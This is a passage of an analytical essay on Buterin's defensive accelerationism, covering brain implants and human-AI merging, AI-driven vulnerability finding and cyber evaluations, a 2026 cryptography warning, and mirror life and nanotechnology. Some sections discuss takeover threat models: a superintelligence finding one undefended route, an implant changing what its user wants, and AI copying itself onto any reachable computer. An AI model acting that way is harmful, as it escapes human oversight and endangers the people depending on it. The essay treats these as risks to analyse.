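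Jiang explains why adding electrodes brings diminishing returns. Extra electrodes make it easier to tell what a user intends, but the user still has to form the intention. The user also has to confirm it, because the brain prepares words and actions that it then suppresses. A machine that sent an angry reply the user had thought of and rejected would be fast, but it would not be carrying out the user's decision.

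Buterin's figure of milliseconds has a similar problem. At 10 bits a second, a person needs about a tenth of a second to answer one yes-or-no question, so a machine that responded in five milliseconds would spend most of its time waiting for the person. If someone takes 10 seconds to decide what to ask an AI system, 8 to type it, 2 to wait and 20 to read the answer, an implant that removed all the typing and waiting would save a quarter of that time.

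There may be more to gain from helping people take in information from AI faster, which requires a screen but no surgery. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a paper on how people and AI agents work together, puts the limit on what a person can tell an agent at about 20 bits a second, roughly the rate of speech. It predicts more improvement in how fast the agent can inform the person, because a good diagram conveys far more per second than a page of prose.

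Matt Angle, who works at the implant maker Paradromics and so has an interest in the matter, defends high data rates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a ball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture requires a one-bit decision, but the fun comes from seeing, aiming and throwing. Someone who has lost her sight wants to see her children's faces again, and a spoken description is a poor substitute. This is a strong argument for better medical implants, but it doesn't show that they would help anyone make judgments faster.

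The low rate limits how much a person can contribute to a machine's work more than it limits her ability to control the machine. Choosing one plan out of 1,000 takes about ten bits, and ordering a machine to stop takes one. A person could control a very fast system with very little information if she understood the choices, but understanding them takes time, and an implant that reads her intentions doesn't reduce that time.

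### Whether augmentation could arrive before superintelligence

Buterin gives no dates for his path, and it helps with superintelligence only if people get far enough along it before superintelligence arrives. While speech implants went from laboratory tests to use in one man's home, the tasks that AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate grew from ones that take people a few minutes to ones that take many hours. Implants would also have to become useful enough to justify brain surgery on healthy people, who can already talk and type faster than the 56 words a minute that the man in the study reached.

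Biological methods could also raise human intelligence. Parents who use IVF, for example, could choose among their embryos with genetic tests that predict it. If a test predicts a share *r*² of the variation in IQ between people, choosing the best of ten embryos should add about 15 × 1.54 × √(*r*²/2) points on average. Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, the best of ten typically lies 1.54 standard deviations above the average, and *r*² is halved because siblings differ less than strangers. A test that predicted half the variation would add about 11.5 points, which matches an estimate that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published in 2014. Ehud Karavani and colleagues expected the tests available in 2019 to add about 2.5.

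Even the larger gain would come late, because a child from an embryo chosen today would be born in 2027 and turn 25 in 2052. Editing the genes of adult brains could work sooner, but it would probably require hundreds of changes in billions of cells, and nobody has shown that it would make an adult more intelligent. Uploading looks even further away. In 2024 researchers finished a wiring map of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and uploading one would require a working copy as well as a map.

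Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to halt advanced AI worldwide and favour using the time to make people more intelligent, in the hope that smarter researchers could solve the alignment problem. This is a form of differential technology development, since it puts human augmentation before superintelligence. Augmentation is attractive because it would add intelligence to people, who already care about other people, whereas AI developers have to make an intelligent system care.

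A critic could reply that a large enough change to a brain might also change its values. If human values would survive such a change, there is also some reason to hope that an AI system's values could survive as it becomes more intelligent. The reply is weaker for modest gains in intelligence, because very intelligent people already exist and have recognisably human values.

The length of the pause is a bigger difficulty. The AI Futures Project's plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, when children from today's embryos would be about 13. A decade might be enough for better implants, or perhaps for the first experiments on adults. AI tools could speed up the laboratory work, but they can't make children grow up faster or replace the years of follow-up needed to show that an implant is safe for 20 years. Augmentation will probably arrive too late to prepare people for superintelligence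 unless the pause lasts decades or superintelligence is much further off than many in the field now believe.

### Who decides in a merged mind

Even if brain-computer interfaces arrived in time, the human share of the thinking would shrink as the machine's contribution grew. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) models the capacity of a person with an implant as Φ + Δ, where Φ is the fixed amount the brain can process and Δ is what the machine adds, which can grow without limit. The human share is therefore Φ/(Φ + Δ), which approaches zero as Δ grows.

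A hospital director named Maya might have an implant linked to an AI system. If the AI does 10% of their combined thinking, it remembers figures and checks her sums. At 50%, they share the planning. At 90%, it works out complete plans and she chooses one. At 99.9%, it does more than 16 hours of thinking for every minute of hers. It has usually identified a problem, compared the options and chosen an answer before she is aware of any of this, and the answer feels to her like her own idea.

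| Artificial share | Total thinking, compared with her brain alone | Capability | Final say | Whether her efforts matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | Slightly better | Hers | Yes |
| 50% | 2 times | Clearly better | Hers, and she can check much of the work | Yes |
| 90% | 10 times | Far better | Hers, but the machine frames her choices | Yes, mainly in choosing |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | Perhaps enough to keep up with a fast AI system | Doubtful | Only if the machine's work counts as hers |

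The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers give the best case for saying that Maya is still in charge in the last row. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), they describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga. Their argument relies on Otto always having the notebook with him, being able to consult it easily and trusting what he has written there. Maya's implant would meet these conditions better than any notebook. If it is part of her mind, then she is the one who decides, whatever the share.

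Someone who accepts this could add that people already do very little of their thinking consciously. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about 100 million times as much information as behaviour uses, yet nobody feels enslaved by the parts of the brain that filter it.

But Otto's notebook can't make plans. Clark and Chalmers also note that he consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they are unsure whether this is necessary. Maya never considered most of the beliefs in her implant. Her visual system is a poor comparison too, because it developed with her, has no aims that compete with hers, and doesn't receive updates from a company. So the artificial share alone doesn't determine who decides. Where the machine's goals come from and who can change them matter more.

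The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that a person would survive merging with AI. In *Artificial You* (2019), she examines the popular idea that a person is a pattern, like a program, that could run on a different machine. Suppose a company scans Maya's brain and starts two uploads. Both have her memories and claim to be her, but they are two people, so they can't both be the one person who was scanned. If the scan left the original Maya alive, she would be very unlikely to accept death just because the copies were doing well. Schneider also argues that nobody knows whether computer chips can support consciousness. If they can't, replacing a brain with chips bit by bit would gradually end the person's conscious experience, possibly without any change in behaviour.

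Schneider doesn't claim to know which theory of personal identity is right, and she advises people to be very wary of drastic changes to the brain while the question is open. This seems sensible, and it undermines Buterin's remark about backups. If a person survives only as long as her brain does, a backup can keep her family company but doesn't save her from death. Schneider's argument is much weaker against Maya at 10% or 50%, when her brain is intact and does much of the work.

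Whether or not someone who merges with an AI remains the same person, a disagreement between the person and the machine can show who has the final say. Suppose Maya wants to keep a children's ward open, but the machine's calculations favor closing it. If she can overrule the machine and keep the ward open, she still has the final say, though she may rarely dare to use it. But an implant that writes to the brain could also change what she wants. She would then feel sure that closing the ward was right, and there would be no disagreement to test. An outside adviser, by contrast, has to persuade her with words, which she can think over or show to a friend.

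For the same reason, merging doesn't remove the alignment problem. The machine in Maya's implant needs the right goals just as much as one on her desk, and if its goals are wrong, it has direct access to her brain. If engineers learned to build a machine that reliably served her, it could also do so from her desk. The implant would then add only a faster connection, which the 10-bit estimate suggests is worth rather little.

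A merged mind that waits for its human part will be slower than an AI system that doesn't wait for a human, just as any human check adds delay. Maya can remove the delay by letting the machine go ahead without her, but then she gives up the supervision that was the point of merging. At 90%, her efforts could still matter to her patients because her choices affect which plan the hospital follows, but at 99.9% they matter in that way only if the machine's thoughts are also hers, and Clark and Chalmers's conditions aren't enough to establish that.

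### Makers, rivals and people who refuse

An implant also depends on whoever maintains it. Zheng and Meister describe patients who received electronic eye implants to restore some sight. The main companies behind the devices went out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. All the electrodes in the 15 studies reviewed in *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* came from one supplier, Blackrock Neurotech.

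Privacy is another worry. Kunz and colleagues found that a decoder trained only on attempted speech could also partly decode inner speech. When two participants silently counted coloured shapes, a decoder detected rising numbers, although nobody had told them to count in words. The researchers showed that such leaks can be prevented by training a decoder to ignore inner speech, or by keeping it locked until the user thinks of a chosen keyword. These protections work as long as the people who control the software leave them in place, and a police state would have strong reasons to remove them.

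Buterin knows that BCIs could be dangerous in the wrong hands. He would like a security-focused open-source movement to lead the work, instead of closed companies and venture capital funds. Open code would let outsiders look for hidden functions, and it might let someone else maintain an implant after its maker had failed. Nielsen is more pessimistic. He thinks technology gives toolmakers control even when it is open source, because only a tiny fraction of people can change the code. He could in principle rewrite his web browser, but in practice he uses it as it comes. He considers the reply that a superintelligence could rewrite it for him, and answers that even saying exactly what you want takes great skill. The problem is worse when the software helps shape what you want.

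People might also upgrade without really wanting to. If Maya's hospital does ten times as much planning as its rivals, the rivals' managers will have to get implants or lose their jobs. Once all the managers have implants, no hospital has an advantage, even though they have all had surgery. The same pressure then pushes the artificial share higher. Every manager might prefer to stop at 50%, where they can still check the work, yet end up at 99.9% because somebody else didn't stop. Laws could set a limit, much as sports ban doping, but they would have to cover every country whose companies compete.

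Buterin replies that all these problems would be worse with superintelligent AIs that act independently of humans. He also says that a divide between enhanced and unenhanced people already exists, because some people can use ChatGPT and others can't. The comparison is weak, since anyone can start or stop using a chatbot within a day. His first point is more persuasive, but merging adds a danger of its own, because a merged superintelligence might inherit from its human part the desire to dominate that Pinker says machines need not have.

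People who refuse to merge with AI would be in much the same position as humans in the Culture novels. Merged people would understand more, act faster and make the decisions that shape the world, and the rest would depend on their goodwill. Amish communities show that people can turn down much of modern technology and live well among neighbours who use it, but they rely on those neighbours' laws and soldiers for protection. If only some people merge, the others could become pets of the merged people instead of the machines. OpenAI's proposal to keep AI within limits set relative to human abilities would then have to specify whether those limits are based on merged or unmerged humans.

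## Using AI to strengthen defences

Buterin wants people to build better defences, and many of those defences now use AI. This seems to conflict with defensive accelerationism's call for unique caution about advanced AI. The conflict is mild for epidemics, because AI systems built for a single task can do most of the useful work. It is much sharper for software, because the best tools for finding flaws are frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. So far, AI also seems to have sped up finding flaws more than repairing them.

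### Three defences and the AI they need

A software flaw is a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner did not want. An AI system can read the code, find a likely mistake, write a correction and test whether the program still works. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for systems that did all this without human help. The systems found 54 flaws the organisers had planted in real programs and repaired 43 of them, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a repair.

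Those systems combined older testing software with general language models, which have since become much better at the work. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had not specifically trained Claude Mythos Preview to find or exploit flaws, and that the skill came from general improvements in programming and reasoning. Defenders who want the best tool therefore can't just choose a narrow one, although older models still catch plenty of simpler mistakes.

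Programs without general intelligence can search sewage data, news reports and social media for signs of an unusual disease. Buterin thinks good monitoring of public data might have revealed Covid as much as a month sooner. If cases double every three days, a warning 30 days earlier comes when there are about a thousandth as many cases.

Vaccine designers also have good narrow tools, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and so helps researchers choose which part of a virus to show the immune system. But design accounted for little of the wait for Covid vaccines. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it 342 days after publication. A perfect AI designer would have saved less than 1% of that time. Buterin hopes people around the world can have a vaccine or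 other protection within a month of a pandemic starting. Faster trials and local factories matter more for that goal than a more capable model.

Community Notes, Twitter's system of crowd-written fact checks, is one of Buterin's favourite tools for judging claims, and one of the simplest. It displays a note when people who usually disagree find it helpful. Because people judge the notes, the algorithm only has to compare their ratings.

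Fraud is harder because the warnings must be right most of the time. Suppose one message in 1,000 is a scam, and a detector catches 99% of scams but also flags 1% of honest messages. Among 100,000 messages, it will flag 99 scams and 999 honest messages, so only 9% of its warnings will be correct, and people will soon ignore them. If it flags just one honest message in 10,000, about 91% of its warnings will be correct. A list of known scam sites can be that accurate for old tricks. Detecting a new trick in an ordinary conversation requires understanding the conversation, which general models do better. They needn't be the latest models, but whoever runs an assistant that reads everyone's messages still has a lot of power over what people believe.

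### Exposure to a single flaw

The most obvious way for AI-powered defence to fail is that attackers use the same skill. How much that matters depends on timing. Exposure to a flaw is the number of days until people repair it minus the number of days until attackers find it, or zero if the repair comes first. With some invented numbers:

| | Days to repair | Days until attackers find it | Days of exposure |
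|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| AI speeds up both sides | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| AI mainly speeds up attackers | 60 | 5 | 55 |

In the second row, repair is three times as fast as before, but exposure falls by only five days because the defenders have saved 60 days and the attackers 55. The third row shows that defenders can end up much worse off even when repair is a third faster than it was without AI.

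Figures from before the 2026 models look uncomfortably like the third row. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, once a fix was available, organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, and about 8% were still open after a year. The security company Mandiant found that the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. The two companies looked at different sets of flaws, so subtracting one figure from the other gives only a rough idea of exposure.

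A fix can be written quickly, as DARPA's 45 minutes shows, but hospitals take longer to put it in place because they have to test it, find a time to switch off their machines and install it on every one. Some equipment can't accept a fix at all.

Evidence from 2026 on repairing the flaws that AI finds is mixed. In March, Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks and that Mozilla had fixed most of them in its next release. But when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a month later, it said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in many programs and that developers had fixed fewer than 1% of them. Many of the discoveries were recent, so this figure measures the backlog, not the speed of repair. Still, Mozilla has a paid security team, while much of the software that others rely on is maintained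 by volunteers, who face the same shortage of human attention that the studies of code review found.

### What the cyber evaluations show

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured AI models' ability to attack computer systems, using a time horizon like METR's but for hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, which raised the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied. AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

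On AISI's hardest individual tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.4 succeeded 52.4% of the time. AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges.

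These are strong results, but the ranges had no security staff trying to stop the model, so the results don't show that it could break into a well-defended company. They also provide little evidence about defence, and no comparable series of tests measures how quickly organisations with the same models could find and repair their own flaws.

Defenders get some help from the delay before open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up with closed ones. The most capable open-weight model that AISI had tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on the ranges. It was therefore four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months in earlier tests. A joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading closed American models.

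A lead of four to seven months is longer than the 55 days organisations took to repair half of the flaws Verizon tracked. If defenders can use a new model immediately, they can do a great deal before attackers can download an equally capable one. But the lead won't protect organisations that take a year to make repairs, and it doesn't help against someone who misuses or steals a closed model. Relying on it is also awkward for Buterin, who sympathises with the labs that release open weights. Mowshowitz expects AI to crack things that nobody thought of in advance, and warns that some of the consequences could be terrifying if closed American models did not have a large lead.

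### Why more investment can favour attackers first

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) offers a reason for cautious hope. In its models of ground invasions and attacks on software, when both sides put in more effort, attackers benefit if both were doing little and defenders benefit if both were already doing a lot. An army too small to guard a long border leaves gaps that an invader with more troops can exploit. Those gaps disappear once the defending army is large enough to cover the whole border.

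In a simplified model, a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have an independent chance *p* of finding any one of them. Attackers can use any flaw they find that defenders haven't repaired. If defenders repair everything they find, attackers can use 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) flaws on average. If defenders repair only a share *r* of what they find in time, the average is 100 × *p* × (1 − *rp*).

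| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair 80% in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 |

When AI raises the share of flaws that attackers and defenders can each find from 10% to 50%, the program becomes much less safe, but at 99% it is safer than it was at the start. The last column, where defenders repair only 80% of the flaws they find, matters more for 2026. Attackers there still have 21 flaws to use, even when both sides can find nearly every flaw in the program. Defenders therefore reach the optimistic end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve only if they can repair flaws as fast as they find them.

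The calculation leaves out two factors. Attackers and defenders who use similar models will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders if they search first. But programmers keep writing new software, now often with AI, which adds new flaws to the original 100.

Better programming methods could also reduce the number of mistakes in software. Programmers can use languages that rule out entire types of mistakes, or can prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. AI is becoming good at writing such proofs, and a small, simple program can check them. Checkable proofs are one of the best answers to the apparent contradiction in d/acc, since a defender can accept a checked proof without trusting the system that wrote it. However, the proof covers only what the specification mentions, and somebody has to get the specification right.

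### When defence pays for capability

Successful AI-powered defence could also speed up progress towards the systems that d/acc supporters fear. Suppose a bank pays for a frontier model because nothing else finds flaws as well. Its money helps the developer train a stronger model. Within months, attackers have something similar to the first model, so the bank buys the second. The bank and the developer's other customers act sensibly each time, but their combined spending funds the faster progress.

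The size of this effect is hard to judge, because developers sell frontier models for many purposes and would probably have built the next one even if no bank had wanted protection. The political effect may be larger. In a joint statement on 2 December 2026, the US National Cyber Director's office, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency described American leadership in AI, which they call "Super Intelligence", as essential to the security of the country's digital infrastructure. A government that believes this will see any proposal to slow AI down as a proposal to weaken its defences.

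Defenders can limit how much they add to demand for frontier models by using narrow tools or older models where those are good enough, and by spending more on installing software fixes. Epidemic monitoring and air filters add almost nothing to that demand. Software security is the one area where defenders need almost the same models that developers want to build.

### The December 2026 warning about cryptography

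The agencies were writing about cryptography, the mathematics used to keep messages secret and prove who sent them. It is perhaps the purest d/acc technology because it protects people without a central authority. Both Ethereum and Buterin's proposals for private proofs of citizenship depend on it.

Encryption gives defenders a great advantage because adding one bit to a secret key doubles the number of possible keys but takes the user almost no extra computation. A computer that could try keys 1,000 times as fast would cancel out only about ten bits. The main danger from AI is therefore that it might find a mathematical shortcut, rather than that it might try keys faster. The security of many systems rests on the belief that certain mathematical problems have no quick solution. In most cases nobody has proved this, and a clever enough mathematician, human or artificial, might find one.

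In their statement, the NSA and the other agencies wrote that frontier models had solved open mathematical problems, and that this had "real implications" for cryptographic systems. American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. In consultation with the companies, the agencies concluded that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to it, but they urged industry and government to upgrade quickly.

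That wording rules out a general collapse today, but not a narrower or later threat. In separate advice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries, along with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that this advice was mainly for the government's most sensitive networks, which need to stay secure for a long time. The experts Geller (2026) interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

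The agencies didn't identify the discoveries, but Anthropic had published one two days earlier. Governments are moving to "post-quantum" cryptography, which should resist future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Two of the main standards rely on lattices, regular grids of points in very many dimensions. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that an unreleased Claude model found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind them. Anthropic said that this did not break the standards in practice, but that it was now somewhat less confident in them over the long run. The cryptographer Christopher Peikert said that Anthropic had found no better attack on the adopted standards, and that some other lattice designs now looked more secure. Defenders can therefore treat the research both as a warning and as evidence about which defences to choose.

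The exposure calculation has to change for secrets, because nobody can repair a message that an adversary has already copied. The NSA has warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later, according to the Free Press Journal. By the cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule, some of the data is already at risk if the years it must stay secret plus the years needed to switch to safer methods exceed the years until someone can break the old method. For example, if medical records should stay private for 20 years and hospitals finish switching in 2030, the deadline the US government has set for its own systems, anyone who learns to break the old method before 2050 could read records sent just before the switch.

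Blockchains are also harder to upgrade. A bank can order an upgrade and issue new keys to all its customers. On Ethereum, many independent groups have to agree to a change in the rules, and owners may then have to move their own funds to safer accounts. Some will have lost their keys or stopped paying attention. Decentralisation leaves no single authority for an attacker to capture, but it also means that nobody can order a quick repair. There seems to be time for now. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase saw no immediate threat to Bitcoin or Ethereum in Anthropic's work.

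Supporters of d/acc also have reason to be uncomfortable that the warning came from a few companies with closed models, and that those companies told the government first. Their discretion probably made everyone safer, but people who had chosen cryptography to avoid having to trust a powerful institution were relying on several such institutions in this case.

### Shapira's objection and Buterin's answer

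All of these defences assume an opponent that defenders could in principle keep up with. In a 2025 debate with Buterin, Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and considers extinction by AI likely, argued that d/acc's defences do not scale to superintelligence. Vaccines, air filters and corrected software may hold against people, or against AI systems somewhat more capable than people. A system far more capable than either would need to find only one route that nobody had thought to defend.

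Buterin has argued elsewhere that a field favouring attackers isn't fatal, since fields that favour defenders can compensate. That may be true of wars between countries, but it doesn't help much here. An opponent free to choose its method would attack in the field with the weakest defences, and strong encryption offers no protection against a biological virus.

He argues more convincingly that defences can be worth building even if they aren't unbeatable. They improve the odds against weaker systems, give people more time, and can themselves get stronger as AI improves. *My response to AI 2027*, also from 2025, develops this last point. In his view, the scenario lets the leading AI gain enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He argues that a world with the technology to kill everyone at once should also have much better medicine and monitoring, and more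 secure computers.

This is a fair criticism of stories in which only the attacker makes progress. How far it answers Shapira depends on how fast the attacker progresses. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin described the worst case of the runaway leader he fears, in which some "magic leap", such as a hundredfold increase in computing power, lets whoever finds it first take over. Defences built with the previous generation of AI would then be of little use. If progress is more gradual, defenders a few months behind the leader might keep up, but only by relying on AI systems nearly as capable as the one they fear and letting them act too fast for people to check. The outcome would then depend on whether those systems were aligned.

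Buterin has conceded part of Shapira's point. In a January 2025 essay quoted by Bitcoinist, he wrote that superintelligence might be as little as five years away and that "we can't just accelerate the good". He also wanted to slow dangerous developments, starting with legal liability for people whose AI systems cause harm. Shapira would stop the development of superintelligence altogether. Buterin is more wary of the power needed to enforce a halt, so he has more reason to want defences that buy time without a halt.

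## Whether synthetic biology and nanotechnology deserve the same exception

Buterin's reasons for treating AI as an exception also apply to at least one other technology, mirror bacteria. Nobody has built them yet, but they might cause an irreversible disaster, and defences would probably not be enough. AI still differs because it could pursue goals of its own, because it could help a few people hold power forever, and because giving it up would mean losing such large benefits. The case for a second exception is strong, but it covers only one narrow kind of experiment, not most of biology.

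### Bill Joy's warning about things that copy themselves

The best-known argument for a wider exception, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), appeared 23 years before Buterin's essay. In it, Joy grouped genetic engineering, robotics (by which he meant intelligent machines) and nanotechnology, which builds things on the scale of molecules. Joy was the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had written widely used software, so readers couldn't easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology.

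He thought these technologies, unlike bombs, could produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but an organism or a tiny machine that copies itself can turn a small accident into a huge one. If one machine and each of its copies built another every hour, there would be about 17 million after a day, provided they didn't run out of materials. If a defence then destroyed 99% of them, the rest could restore their numbers in less than seven hours.

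Joy also worried about how many people could cause such a disaster. Building an atomic bomb took rare materials and closely guarded information, but he expected the new technologies to require only knowledge.

Joy rejected defensive technology, the remedy that d/acc would later recommend. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a shield of defensive nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the living world. Joy replied that the shield might attack the living world by mistake, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He thought defences against dangerous organisms and robots would be just as risky, and concluded that people should give up the most dangerous research, which he called relinquishment. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, followed by the 1972 treaty that banned them.

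That example is weaker than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. Joy did admit that compliance would be difficult to check, because companies would be developing the new technologies for profit and inspecting them all would reduce people's privacy.

Self-replication is also a poor test on its own, because harmless things such as yeast and crops copy themselves too. Buterin barely relies on copying in his case against AI, and most of his fears would remain if there were only ever one superintelligence. Joy himself had a fear about intelligent machines that he did not have about genes, and that would not apply to a plague. He quoted a prediction that people would leave more and more decisions to machines until they depended on them too much to switch them off. The prediction came from the manifesto of Theodore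 Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, whom Joy considered criminally insane.

### Why scientists oppose creating mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because too many molecules would have to change at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

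In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Immune systems rely heavily on the shapes of molecules to recognise invaders, so the scientists expect people, animals and plants to have much weaker defences against mirror bacteria than against ordinary ones. Many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria. The scientists could not rule out mirror bacteria spreading through many ecosystems and causing fatal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

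They had no obvious motive to exaggerate. According to Think Global Health, some of them had spent years working towards the technology they now opposed, and most of the group were sceptical of the danger at first.

Adamala and colleagues also considered defences. People could develop drugs against mirror bacteria and crops that resist them, but nobody could protect every forest and field, and the bacteria would keep evolving. Designing a bacterium that could live only in the laboratory would not be enough either, since accidents happen and other people could repeat the work without the safeguard.

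Society would lose little by giving up mirror bacteria, because chemists can make individual mirror molecules without a living mirror organism. These molecules make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* gives the example of etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients that consists almost entirely of mirror-image amino acids. Adamala and colleagues want work on such molecules to continue.

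Much of the warning is extrapolation, as The Straits Times points out. Mirror bacteria would be handicapped at first because they could use fewer of the nutrients around them, and nobody can confirm how far they would spread without creating them. Such uncertainty is usually a reason to run an experiment, but this experiment could itself cause the disaster. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a 2026 report from the research organisation RAND, which similarly warns that containment might become impossible as soon as the first attempt succeeds.

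### What governments and scientific bodies have decided

Official bodies have responded quickly to a danger that is probably at least ten years away. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, described the risks from self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to agree on red lines. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and called for a worldwide moratorium.

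The United States has taken the most concrete step by barring federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) classifies this work as "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning research that makes a biological agent more dangerous. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

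The policy leaves two large gaps. Laboratories that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and the U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all such research would take new legislation. The policy also usually allows purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents. This second gap could become important. In January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that a sufficiently powerful AI model could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium, according to The Straits Times. No treaty specifically bans the work worldwide.

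In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein and colleagues (2026) think scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. The harder disagreement is over where a ban should begin. Methods for making large mirror molecules are useful in medicine, but they also bring a mirror organism closer. Adamala and colleagues would ban making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins but leave most earlier research unrestricted. In their Straits Times article, co-hosts of a September 2026 Singapore meeting on mirror life favour scrutiny that increases as research gets closer to a living organism. That seems more practical than a single line, because nobody knows yet which route would succeed first.

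### Runaway nanomachines

The fear that machines would destroy life on Earth has weakened since Joy wrote. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler described "assemblers", machines small enough to build things molecule by molecule. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler. Drexler warned that artificial bacteria of this kind might outcompete real ones and reduce the living world to dust within days, a scenario people came to call "grey goo". Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely by 2020. Nobody has built one, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued that machines like Drexler's could never work as described.

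Drexler later came to think that manufacturers would have no use for dangerous, free-living replicators. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler described a "nanofactory", a closed machine in which tiny fixed tools pass parts from one to the next, as on an assembly line. A nanofactory could make the parts for another nanofactory, so production could still grow very fast. But its tools could not move about, and they would need prepared chemicals instead of leaves or soil. A broken nanofactory would stop working, like any other broken machine. Phoenix and Drexler concluded that governments could and should ban free-living replicators, since a ban would not prevent useful manufacturing.

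This is a good answer to the fear of an accident, but somebody might still build a replicator on purpose. Phoenix and Drexler thought this would be very difficult and bring little reward. Replicators would probably also work more slowly than Drexler first feared. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas estimated in 2000 that they would give off a lot of heat as they consumed living matter. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need about 20 months to consume it all, and faster ones would be easier to detect.

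Phoenix and Drexler worried more about military competition, because a country with nanofactories could produce new weapons very quickly. Buterin has a related concern. When he described a runaway leader to 80,000 Hours, he mentioned nanotechnology as one of the sudden leaps. That danger comes from the factories and their owners, and would exist even if nobody ever built a free replicator.

### Six criteria and five technologies

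The arguments of Buterin and Joy suggest six criteria for deciding which technologies deserve an exception.

| | Superintelligent AI | Engineered pathogens | Mirror bacteria | Self-replicating nanomachines | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on goals of its own | Yes, if people build it as an agent | No | No | No | No |
| Copies itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could leave no survivors | Possibly | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly, if they can exist | Unlikely |
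| Could concentrate power permanently | Yes | No | No | No, though nanofactories might | Not so far |
| Outruns any defence | Possibly | No | Probably | Unknown | Mostly |
| Inseparable from its benefits | Partly | Partly | No | No | Mostly not |

Of these technologies, only AI could have goals of its own. Bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug, but they can't work out where survivors are hiding or pretend to be harmless. Unlike nuclear weapons, the other technologies can copy themselves. An AI system, for example, can copy its own software onto any suitable computer it can reach.

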